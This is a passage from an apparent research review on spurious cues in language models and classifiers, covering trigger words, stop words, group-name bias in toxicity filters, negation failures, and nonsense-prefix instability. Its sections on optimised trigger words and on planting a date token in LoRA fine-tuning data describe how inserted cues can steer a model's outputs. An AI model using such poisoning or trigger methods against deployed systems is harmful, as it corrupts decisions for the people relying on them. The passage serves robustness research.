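| No added word | 90.2% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Random word | 71.2% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
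| Optimised word | 25.8% | 25.8% | 83.6% |
| No added word, after retraining | 88.9% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| Optimised word, after retraining | 90.1% | 87.5% | 92.0% |

*Accuracy of ELECTRA-Small on Stanford examples, by correct label.*

Inserting a random word lowered accuracy by 19 points on entailment examples and by very little on the others. Most of the new errors were "neutral" answers, as in the tautology test, and this may again be partly correct behaviour. Optimised words lowered accuracy on entailment examples by 64 points, so the choice of word accounted for about 45 points of that drop. On neutral examples, random words lowered accuracy by only 3 points and optimised words by 61, so the choice of word accounted for nearly all of the drop.

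### What retraining repaired

The last two rows of the table show the results after Verma and Agarwal trained the classifier on a further 6,000 examples. Half of these had a trigger word in front of the hypothesis, and the trigger words were spread evenly across the labels so that they no longer predicted any label. Accuracy on examples with trigger words returned to normal, but accuracy on ordinary entailment and neutral examples fell by one or two points.

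This repair is easy, but the words in the retraining data came from the same search as the words in the test. Naik and colleagues had already found that such a repair can be very narrow. They retrained one of their simpler classifiers on examples ending in "and false is not true", and its accuracy on that phrase rose from 51% to 69%, close to its score on ordinary examples. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49%. The classifier had learned to ignore one phrase, not tautologies in general. The same retraining helped their strongest classifier less. It reached 49% on the phrase it had trained on, and its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 74% to 67%.

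A tougher test is to search for new trigger words after each round of retraining. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this for 100 rounds with film reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews with trigger words added at the start rose from 3% to 49%. However, their search allowed opinion words such as "captivating", which a classifier can reasonably treat as praise. The remaining errors could therefore reflect either a failed repair or a sensible response to added praise.

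### Very common words and stray tokens

Trigger words are usually rare in real documents, but weaker cues can be common. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, studied stop words, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". They deleted everything else from each text, shuffled the remaining words, and trained BERT to predict the label from them. On six two-way tasks where guessing would score 50%, BERT scored between 58% and 77%. In one task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 63%, compared with 67% with the full text.

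Not all of this is spurious, because the standard stop-word list they used includes "no", "not" and "very", and a review full of "not" may really be more likely to be negative.

They also tested whether a classifier that can read the whole text still relies on stop words. They trained BERT on full film reviews from one website and then gave it emotional tweets, in which the same stop words no longer predicted the label. BERT's answers were only mildly biased towards the stop-word pattern of the reviews. A model with the same design but no earlier training on general text showed a much clearer bias. Broad prior training seems to reduce a classifier's dependence on such cues.

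That protection has limits. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a specific task. They used LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights. In one experiment, they inserted a single date at a random place in every training example of one class, then put such a date into all 25,000 test examples. A model fine-tuned on clean data split these test examples 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes. The model trained with the dates assigned 24,686 of them, or 99%, to the class that had contained the dates in training. When the researchers put the dates in the other class's training examples instead, the model assigned 98% of the test examples to that class.

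A cue that is always right during training is an extreme case, and training rewards a model for relying on it. Still, Mateos Salles and colleagues found the same pattern with country names and pieces of web-page code, and in models with up to 8 billion weights. Grammar-correction software and automatic paraphrasing did not reliably remove the stray tokens, because they sometimes treated them as real content. An organisation could create such a cue by accident. If most of the rejected applications in its archive came from an older form with a particular header, a model fine-tuned on that archive could learn to reject applications with that header.

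### Group names in toxicity filters

Artefacts have also affected software in public use. Google's Jigsaw unit runs Perspective, which scores how abusive comments are and helps news sites moderate discussions. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions of Jigsaw's classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

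The cause was in the training data, about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. The word counts as irrelevant here because whether a sentence about a group is abusive should not depend on which group it names.

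To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words to the training data. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, which combined each group name with the same harmless and abusive templates. The differences between groups in how often the classifier flagged harmless sentences shrank by only 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink them, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the amount of data. The classifier still recognised toxic comments in general as well as before.

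Commercial filters still had this problem in 2024. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. One set of 400 statements about Jewish people was half toxic and half harmless. Google's general text-moderation service flagged 385 of them, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

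High error rates like this don't prove that the group names caused the errors, because the harmless statements about one group might be harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also swapped group names within otherwise identical sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. They conclude that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

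A filter that looks for particular words can both flag harmless statements and miss toxic ones, so a low rate of false alarms isn't enough. Perspective flagged only about 1% of the harmless statements in the same collection, but it missed 75% of the toxic ones, many of which contained no slurs.

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that neither general-purpose language models nor specialised filters were consistently more accurate at judging slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's own moderation model, while Google's specialised ShieldGemma did better than the general model from the same family. Even systems with reasonable accuracy tended to treat these uses as hateful. Perspective was among the weakest, which suggests that taking account of context helps. But a slur is a relevant word whose meaning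 depends on the speaker, so this is only indirect evidence about neutral group names, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### What carries over to prompted models

The huge effect of "nobody" probably does not carry over to prompted models. It came from classifiers trained only to match Stanford hypotheses to labels. A prompted model has had no such training for the task, though worked examples in its prompt could introduce similar cues. The trigger words did work on classifiers with different designs, but those had all trained on the same corpus. Wallace and colleagues leave finding triggers that work across datasets to future work.

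The finding about stray tokens applies to models that an organisation fine-tunes on its own records. It gives little reason to expect a date or header to control the output of a model that the organisation only prompts.

Group names are the most likely to cause the same problem in prompted models. They are associated with abuse because of how people write online, and general-purpose models learn from large amounts of that writing. Balancing one labelled dataset would not remove an association that a model has already learned elsewhere.

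The method itself carries over completely, as does the need for a baseline.

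## Negation words in current language models

The first models trained on large amounts of general text often gave the same answer when "not" was added to a sentence. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT and similar models sentences with a gap to fill. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a higher probability after "cannot". In tests on about 43,000 negated sentences, the larger BERT's top answer stayed the same in 0.3% to 54% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. For ELMo, another early model, it stayed the same in up to 89%.

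The test was harsh in one respect, because the models had to fill the gap and could not decline. The fault was also easy to repair in a simple setting. After Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from a small artificial corpus as true or false, it labelled every unseen sentence correctly.

The same models reacted strongly to words they should have ignored. Given "Talk? Birds can", BERT answered "talk". When a plausible wrong answer came first, BERT got wrong 30% to 100% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 12% to 72% when a random word came first.

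These results are dated, but larger models still had the problem. In 2023, *Language models are not naysayers* found that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones.

### Repeating the answer to a negated question

The best recent evidence comes from a test of questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which Yoon and colleagues published in October 2026. They drew their pairs of plain and negated questions from six existing benchmarks (standard test sets). Two cover facts, two require reasoning about invented people and worlds, and two contain questions about images. Each negated question used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

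The scoring has three steps, and a pair goes on to the next step only if it passes the one before. First, the model must answer the plain question correctly. Second, it must give a different answer to the negated question. The answer change rate is the share of correct cases in which it does. Repeating "Madrid", or giving another name for the same city, does not count as a change. Third, the new answer must still be of the right kind, as "Paris" is because it is also a city. The last measure is the share of changed answers that pass this step.

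| Model | Plain questions right | Repeats: facts | Repeats: reasoning | Repeats: images | Repeats: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 44% | 44% | 25% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 41% | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 46% | 56% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 51% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 55% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 56% | 52% | – | 54% |
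| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 73% | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 72% | 71% | – | 71% |

*Repeats are a share of the questions that the model had answered correctly in their plain form. Each benchmark counts equally. Two of the models cannot process images.*

When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind in 87% to 98% of cases. Their main failure was repeating the original answer. The measures don't capture whether a changed answer is true, so the full failure rate could be somewhat higher than the repeat rate.

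The ranking of the models is only rough, because each model was scored on a different set of questions, the ones it had got right. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger models repeated themselves less, the opposite of the 2023 finding. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial system, did no better than the 12-billion-weight Gemma.

GPT-5.6 Luna also scored all the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked its scoring on a sample of answers from Gemma 3 12B and agreed with it on 98% of the decisions about repeats. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the researchers checked only Gemma's answers.

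Besides repeating confident answers more often, the open models tended to have a default answer to negated questions of a given type. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a given country would be right for Spain and wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues compared, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the default.

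### An odd question with many right answers

Hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain, because almost every city in the world is a correct answer. A model might therefore reasonably treat the "not" as a slip and answer "Madrid" to help with the question the user probably meant.

The benchmark's quality checks answer only part of this objection. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning, and negated the whole of the original statement. This removed 17% of the pairs, most of them for failing the last criterion, usually because "never" had added a meaning about time. But the researchers instructed the model not to reject questions for being unusual or having many valid answers, so passing this check doesn't show that a question is natural. The researchers also had people check the wording and scoring, but this doesn't show how people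 would answer the questions.

Having many right answers should make the task easier, since any other city is correct. It also makes repeating the original answer clearly wrong if the question is read literally. The test is therefore good evidence that models often fail to apply an explicit "not" to an answer they readily produce, but much weaker evidence of how often they would misread "not" in an ordinary document, such as a medical note, where the negated statement has a natural purpose.

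### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues also traced how open models produce a different answer when they succeed. A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons respond to patterns by raising or lowering the scores of possible next words. The model forms its answer at the last token of the prompt.

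The researchers ran a model, mainly Gemma 3 12B, on both versions of a question. They then copied one part of the calculation from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference in the model's preference this removed.

Little of the effect of "not" goes straight to the last token, and replacing that direct path undid 1.3% of the difference. In the early layers, the information moves from "not" to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and replacing this path undid up to 15%. In the middle layers, it moves from those words and others to the last token, and replacing the path from either group undid up to 22%.

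The last token receives a general signal that the question is negated, which doesn't yet specify an alternative answer. Negation shifted the model's internal representation at that token in nearly the same direction whatever the question was. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. In a follow-up on factual questions, the same subtraction restored it in 57% of cases for Gemma 3 12B and 50% for Gemma 3 4B, but only 21% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for Qwen3.5 9B. The evidence for a general signal is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for the other models.

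In the later layers, the signal sets off three changes:

- Attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" by drawing on the word "Spain" now draw on it less. In one of them, the share of attention going to such words fell from 36% to 9%.
- Other heads draw more on "the capital of". They raise the scores of cities in general, which keeps the answer to the right kind.
- A small set of neurons shifts the preference towards a particular city, such as Paris.

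The neurons had a large effect for their number. Resetting 256 of them, out of about 353,000 in the later layers, undid 25% of the difference, while resetting 256 random ones undid 0.1%. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the original answer became far less probable and the alternative became slightly less probable too. Much of the neurons' effect must therefore come from making the original answer, "Madrid", less probable, not from promoting the alternative.

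The neurons also promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with research suggesting that people first bring the original meaning to mind and then use it to work out what to exclude. The models they studied weaken the original answer and strengthen one of the usual candidates, but don't reliably ensure that the two are different.

### Why confident answers survive

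When a model repeats its answer, this process still runs but has less effect. In the attention head described above, attention to words like "Spain" fell to 17% in failed cases and to 9% in successful ones.

The researchers tested whether a stronger correction would help on 606 factual questions where Gemma 3 12B had repeated itself. Stopping five retrieval heads from drawing on the answer-related words reduced the repeats only from 100% to 95%. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons reduced them to 59%, and doing both reduced them to 58%. A weak correction therefore causes some of the failures, but strengthening the parts the researchers had identified left more than half of them unfixed.

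Confidence predicts that a model will repeat its original answer, though the reason is still unclear. The model may retrieve confident answers more strongly, so that the usual correction can't overcome them, but the evidence for this explanation is poor. Yoon and colleagues measured how much support the retrieval heads gave the original answer in the plain question. They found no sign in any of four models that this support was greater in the cases that later failed, and in Gemma 3 4B it was smaller.

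### Training a stronger correction

The proposed remedy makes the correction larger when the original answer was more confident. It starts from the scores that the unmodified model gives to each possible first token of the answer, and exaggerates the change that negation causes:

target score = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

Suppose the plain question gives Madrid a score of 10 and Paris a score of 6, and the negated question gives them 8 and 7. Negation has moved both scores in the right direction, but Madrid's is still higher. The method raises β from 1 until another token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led the runner-up on the plain question, which here is 4 points. With β at about 2.7, Madrid's target falls to 4.7 and Paris's rises to 8.7. The method then trains the model to match these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to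 plain questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B in this way on one of the factual benchmarks. Its answer change rate rose from 58% to 97% on that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the five other benchmarks. At least 97% of the changed answers were of the right kind, and the model's average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Standard training methods changed answers about as often but had worse side effects. Two methods that penalised the original answer often led to replies of the wrong kind. Another trained the model on specific alternatives. On the benchmark used for training, the model then gave its most common answer in each category about 92% of the time. When that was also the original answer, the model did worse than before training, changing it 19% of the time instead of 34%.

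The new method improved to only 40% on those questions and reached 67% on the rest. Both figures are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 85% or more, so the two analyses must have covered or weighted the cases differently. It is therefore uncertain how well the method overcomes a model's favourites.

### Weak correction or late interference

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave a different explanation of why negation fails. They studied 648 sentence pairs with a fixed pattern, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They considered two ways that two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, might handle such a sentence. A model could suppress words related to "amphibian", or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal".

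They found both construction and suppression, with construction more prominent. In Llama, the middle layers promoted words related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of examples. These layers suppressed words related to the original concept in just over 30%.

Both studies found that information about "not" first reaches other words in the sentence, and that the middle layers then carry the result to the last token. They also found that suppression and promotion work together, and that negation affects the calculation even when the answer is wrong. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) adds support from translation. In six open models, a direction taken from the internal representations of one language could add or remove negation in another. The same models translated negated sentences reliably, so whether a model has trouble with negation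 depends on the task.

The studies disagree about why models mishandle negation. Zhou and colleagues argue that models process negation correctly, but that attention heads in later layers then override the result by promoting words that often occur with the negated concept. Consistent with this, OLMo 2's accuracy on negated sentences dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests that it learned the misleading associations first. Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the model's correction for negation, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude.

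Both explanations could be right, since neither accounts for all the failures. Blocking the later heads still left about a third of the negated sentences wrong in the first study, and strengthening the correction still left more than half of the repeats in the second. The difference between the studies may also come partly from their test sentences. "Not a gas" has natural opposites that a model can construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" doesn't point to any particular city, so a model may default to one it often produces. Neither study could examine the internals of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so it is unknown whether either explanation applies to them.

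### Negation compared with other changes to a text

Errors caused by negation would matter less if any small edit caused as many. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared negation with up to 16 other changes, including spelling mistakes, synonyms, casual style and Singaporean English. They made about 100 altered examples for each change in each of six tasks. Their main measure is the share of examples that a model got right in only one of the two versions, original or altered.

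The table separates three standard models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) from two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1), which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Task | Negation: standard | Negation: reasoning | All changes: standard | All changes: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 6% | 13% | 7% | 11% |
| Spotting contradictions in dialogue | 30% | 25% | 7% | 8% |
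| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 23% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 17% | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| School mathematics | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Following instructions | 23% | 23% | 10% | 11% |

*Averages of the models' scores in FLUKE. For finding names, the figure is the average change in an accuracy score.*

Negation caused far more instability than the average change did in every task except finding names. It also changed the correct answer in 41% to 53% of the altered examples for dialogue, pronouns and film reviews. The scores therefore combine cases where a model missed a "not" that changed the correct answer with cases where it reacted to one that didn't.

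The mathematics problems help test the objection that the questions are odd, because they are ordinary questions with one right answer. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the model must say how many students are not. The answer is 17, but it becomes 7 if the problem says that those fractions are *not* on the team. Negation changed whether the model answered correctly in 7% of such problems for GPT-5 and 9% for DeepSeek R1. These rates are much lower than those of Yoon and colleagues, which suggests that questions like the one about the capital of Spain exaggerate the problem for everyday text, although the models and measures differ.

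Otmakhova and colleagues report that, across all the changes they made to the text, reasoning models were less robust than standard ones at finding names and spotting contradictions. On negation alone, however, the reasoning models did better at spotting contradictions. The reasoning models also ran at a temperature of 1 and the standard models at 0, so some of the reasoning models' answers would probably have changed even if the text had not. DeepSeek R1's results for finding names look like this kind of noise, because its score moved by 8 to 15 points after nearly every change, including a single misspelt word.

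Larger models were only slightly less affected by negation. In the mathematics task, negation affected 22% of problems for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 17% for the 70-billion model and 18% for the 405-billion model. Telling GPT-5 that someone had added a negation to the text did not consistently improve its results.

### Negation that makes no difference

Most of this evidence concerns a "not" that changes the right answer. The most direct test of an irrelevant "not" in prompted models is already old. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tautology test on MultiNLI, adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%.

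Much of that fall had nothing to do with negation. In a separate set of examples, the researchers added phrases without negation, such as "red is red", repeated five times at various positions, and GPT-4 scored 67%. This suggests that negation accounted for perhaps 13 of the 31 points lost, although the control is rough because the added text was longer and not always in the same place. Gemini Pro scored 53% with the negated phrases and 56% with the plain ones. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 65% with the negated phrases and 58% with the plain ones. An effect that varies this much is weak evidence that prompted models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

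Two of the six added phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are also disputable claims rather than tautologies, so a careful reader might answer "neutral" to a hypothesis that contains one.

No published work seems to have repeated this test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is the name-finding task in FLUKE, because negating a sentence rarely changes which words in it are names. Negation lowered performance on that task about as much as the average edit did, for both standard and reasoning models. This is evidence against a special over-reaction to "not", but it comes from only one task with about 100 examples.

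Evidence from fact-checking is even less direct. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) used prompts that leaned towards supporting or refuting a claim. The slant changed about half of the retrieved documents, but Llama 3.1's verdicts shifted by only 0% to 4%. The experiment varied the slant of the whole prompt, so it did not isolate the effect of negation words.

Models still over-react to some surface cues. In *BAIT* (2026), six models marked passages in news articles that might trigger a cognitive bias in readers. Of the passages that the models marked for negativity bias but human annotators had not marked for any bias, 59% contained a word with an unpleasant meaning, compared with 20% of random text. All six models marked a plain report of a death toll. However, a model could over-react to unpleasant words without having trouble with "not".

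## Meaningless text: steady accuracy and changed answers

Nonsense strings have no meaning for a model to misread, so they test general instability more cleanly than a stray "not" does. In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put strings of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", in front of exam questions. The strings barely changed the models' overall accuracy, but they did change how often the models got particular questions right, sometimes for the better.

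For example, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 20 when asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9. With nonsense in front of the question, it divided 22 by 2 correctly, then added 9 to 11 and got 19. GPT-5.4 was also asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but correctly chose E when the nonsense was added. Either change could be due to chance, so the researchers asked every question many times.

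### Two measures of instability

To make the strings, they combined letters at random, removed any real English words, and drew on the 10,000 invented words that remained. The main test used ten strings, each about 10,000 tokens long. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects
- GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many fields
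- SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions

The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, giving only a brief explanation each time.

For each question *i*, the change is:

Δᵢ = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it

Two measures summarise these changes over N questions:

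mean absolute change = ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N| ) / N

worst-tenth loss = the average fall in accuracy among the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ

Suppose an exam has ten questions, and the added text doesn't change the model's accuracy on the first seven. On the eighth, accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. On the ninth it rises from 50% to 70%, and on the tenth from 40% to 60%. The average change is (−40 + 20 + 20)/10 = 0, so the exam score stays the same. The mean absolute change is (40 + 20 + 20)/10 = 8 points. A tenth of ten questions is one question, so the worst-tenth loss is the 40-point fall on the eighth.

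The average change is like a net shift. The mean absolute change is like a flip rate, but it compares how often the model is right over many runs instead of comparing two single answers.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Both measures would be positive even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its scores in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average through luck alone. Taking absolute values makes these differences positive, so they can't cancel out. Luck inflates the worst-tenth loss even more, because that measure picks out the questions where the second set of runs went badly. On an exam made up entirely of questions the model answers correctly half the time, the worst tenth would seem to lose about 27 points.

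To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues created 1,000 synthetic experiments in which the added text had no effect. They calculated both measures for these experiments and subtracted the results from the real experiment's measures.

| Model | Mean absolute change, after subtraction | Worst tenth: apparent loss | Worst tenth: noise floor | Worst tenth: remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
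| GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.0 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 11.3 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 21.6 |

*Percentage points of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Rounding explains small discrepancies.*

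For GPT-5.5, more than half of the apparent loss in the worst tenth of questions was noise. The remaining loss of 12.2 points was far larger than the change in its average accuracy, which was at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points in its worst tenth, so on many of those questions the nonsense changed it from usually right to usually wrong.

Subtraction probably understates the effect, because noise can hide a real change as well as create a false one. The researchers also used half of the runs to choose the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the loss, which was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3. The GPT-5.5 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4, because a tenth of this benchmark is only 19 questions.

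The repeated runs would have been necessary even with the temperature set to zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that a model's answers still vary somewhat at that setting.

A paraphrase control is needed to show that nonsense is worse than any other edit, because exceeding the noise floor isn't enough. *Compared to What?* (2026) used both baselines with altered medical questions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the answers changed more than sampling could explain, but some of those changes were no larger than those after a paraphrase.

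Paraphrases also produce the same pattern of steady averages and changed answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models, using settings that remove random sampling. They compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across the rewordings. For GPT-4.1 on short factual questions, accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, but the result differed on 14% of the questions. A small Qwen model had exactly the same accuracy on another benchmark, while 23% of its results differed. (A result here could be right, wrong or a refusal to answer, so not every difference turned a right answer into a wrong one.)

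Nonsense therefore probably has no special effect on these models. As a partial exception, *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that long runs of meaningless tokens could improve performance, particularly on reasoning tasks. But that is an average gain, and the gains in the exam experiment came alongside losses.

### Which questions change

A string of only ten tokens produced measurable instability. Longer strings generally had larger effects. The worst-tenth loss was still growing at 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, but it stopped growing after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5.

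The length of the meaningless text also affected which answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). A short string is therefore a poor guide to which answers a long one will change.

The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another. Noise can't fully explain this, because each model's pattern was fairly repeatable. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one half of a model's runs correlated at 0.60 to 0.87 with those in the other half. Even a modest true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have produced a measured correlation of at least 0.22. Testing one model therefore reveals little about which questions are fragile for another.

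A model's uncertainty about a question helps predict how much adding nonsense will change its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty on the runs without nonsense as *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of correct answers. This is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. For GPT-5.4, its correlation with the squared size of the change was 0.21, though noise in the estimates would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change, so it doesn't help predict whether the answers will get better or worse.

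Such a correlation could arise simply because an accuracy of 50% can move far in either direction, whereas one of 99% can hardly rise. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The correlation was still 0.21. When they simulated nonsense that shifted every question's log-odds equally, the correlation was close to zero.

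### The gap between exams and screening

These results come from exam questions with one right answer, which the models mostly answered without reasoning. The experiment included no applicants or patients and no rules for accepting or rejecting them, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how many screening decisions would flip. A model applying a lender's fixed credit-score threshold might change its answer much less often than one answering a hard science question, while a model given a vague instruction to pick "promising" candidates might change its answer more often.

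The two measures also track right and wrong answers, not approvals and refusals. Accuracy could rise because the model approves more people who qualify or because it refuses more who don't, so the experiment can't show whether meaningless text shifts decisions towards approval or refusal.

The result for ten tokens is more relevant to most applications than the result for 10,000. Few applications begin with 10,000 tokens of invented words, but a reference code or a badly scanned header could easily be ten tokens long. The researchers also found instability after random real words, web pages and earlier unrelated questions, so it doesn't depend on the text being gibberish.

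### What more reasoning repairs

Users can often set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. For GPT-5.4, raising reasoning from none to low sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tenth loss further for either model.

Reasoning seems to reduce some kinds of mistakes more than others. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors of the kind that produced the answer 19 above, but it still often answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

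Asking GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, to think step by step helped most on academic questions:

| Benchmark | Mean absolute change: brief answer | Mean absolute change: step by step | Worst-tenth loss: brief answer | Worst-tenth loss: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
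| SimpleQA Verified | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

*Percentage points of accuracy for GPT-4.1, after subtracting the noise floor.*

The smaller improvement on SimpleQA makes sense, since a model can redo a sum but can't work out a football result it has misremembered. The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence about stability, because GPT-4.1 got only about 4% of those questions right and so had few right answers that could change to wrong ones.

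In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit from step-by-step reasoning. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typing errors, missing common words or extra spaces, reasoning reduced the average loss of accuracy only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning may have helped less because typing errors damage the question itself, whereas nonsense in front leaves it intact. The measures also differ, because an average loss doesn't count changes that cancel out.

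Added text can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare in front of Olympiad mathematics problems. Five reasoning models wrote 14% to 51% fewer reasoning tokens, and their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points. In closer tests of two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. The models mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer.

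Rodionov and colleagues then made models check again by adding an instruction at the end of their reasoning. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in place. When they removed the Shakespeare before the extra check, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it had scored without any added text. The irrelevant text therefore seems to make checking less effective as well as less frequent, and asking for more reasoning helps less than removing the text.

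Shorter reasoning can't fully explain what remained after nonsense, though. At the high setting, GPT-5.5 used 516 reasoning tokens with the nonsense and 522 without it, and GPT-5.4 used slightly more with the nonsense than without it.

Longer reasoning can accompany worse answers when the added text is misleading. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Opus 4's accuracy on simple counting questions with distracting details fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers to each question by length and found the same tendency across its models when misleading passages were present. That comparison doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more.

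### Instability during training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on large amounts of general text, then train it in later stages to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 3 7B through these stages, using strings of 1,000 tokens and 500 questions from MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. They read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, so they had no sampling noise to subtract.

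Instability appeared during pretraining, as the model became better at the questions. It rose sharply early in the next stage, which used a more selective mix of data, and then settled at a lower level. Training on example answers to instructions changed accuracy modestly but raised instability substantially. Training on people's preferences raised both accuracy and instability.

The worst-tenth loss rose similarly in two other model families between the version with only general training and the finished one. For Qwen3.5 9B, it grew from 13.7 to 21.3 points, while accuracy went from 72.5% to 73.8%. For Gemma 4 12B, it grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points, while accuracy improved from 58.5% to 78.5%.

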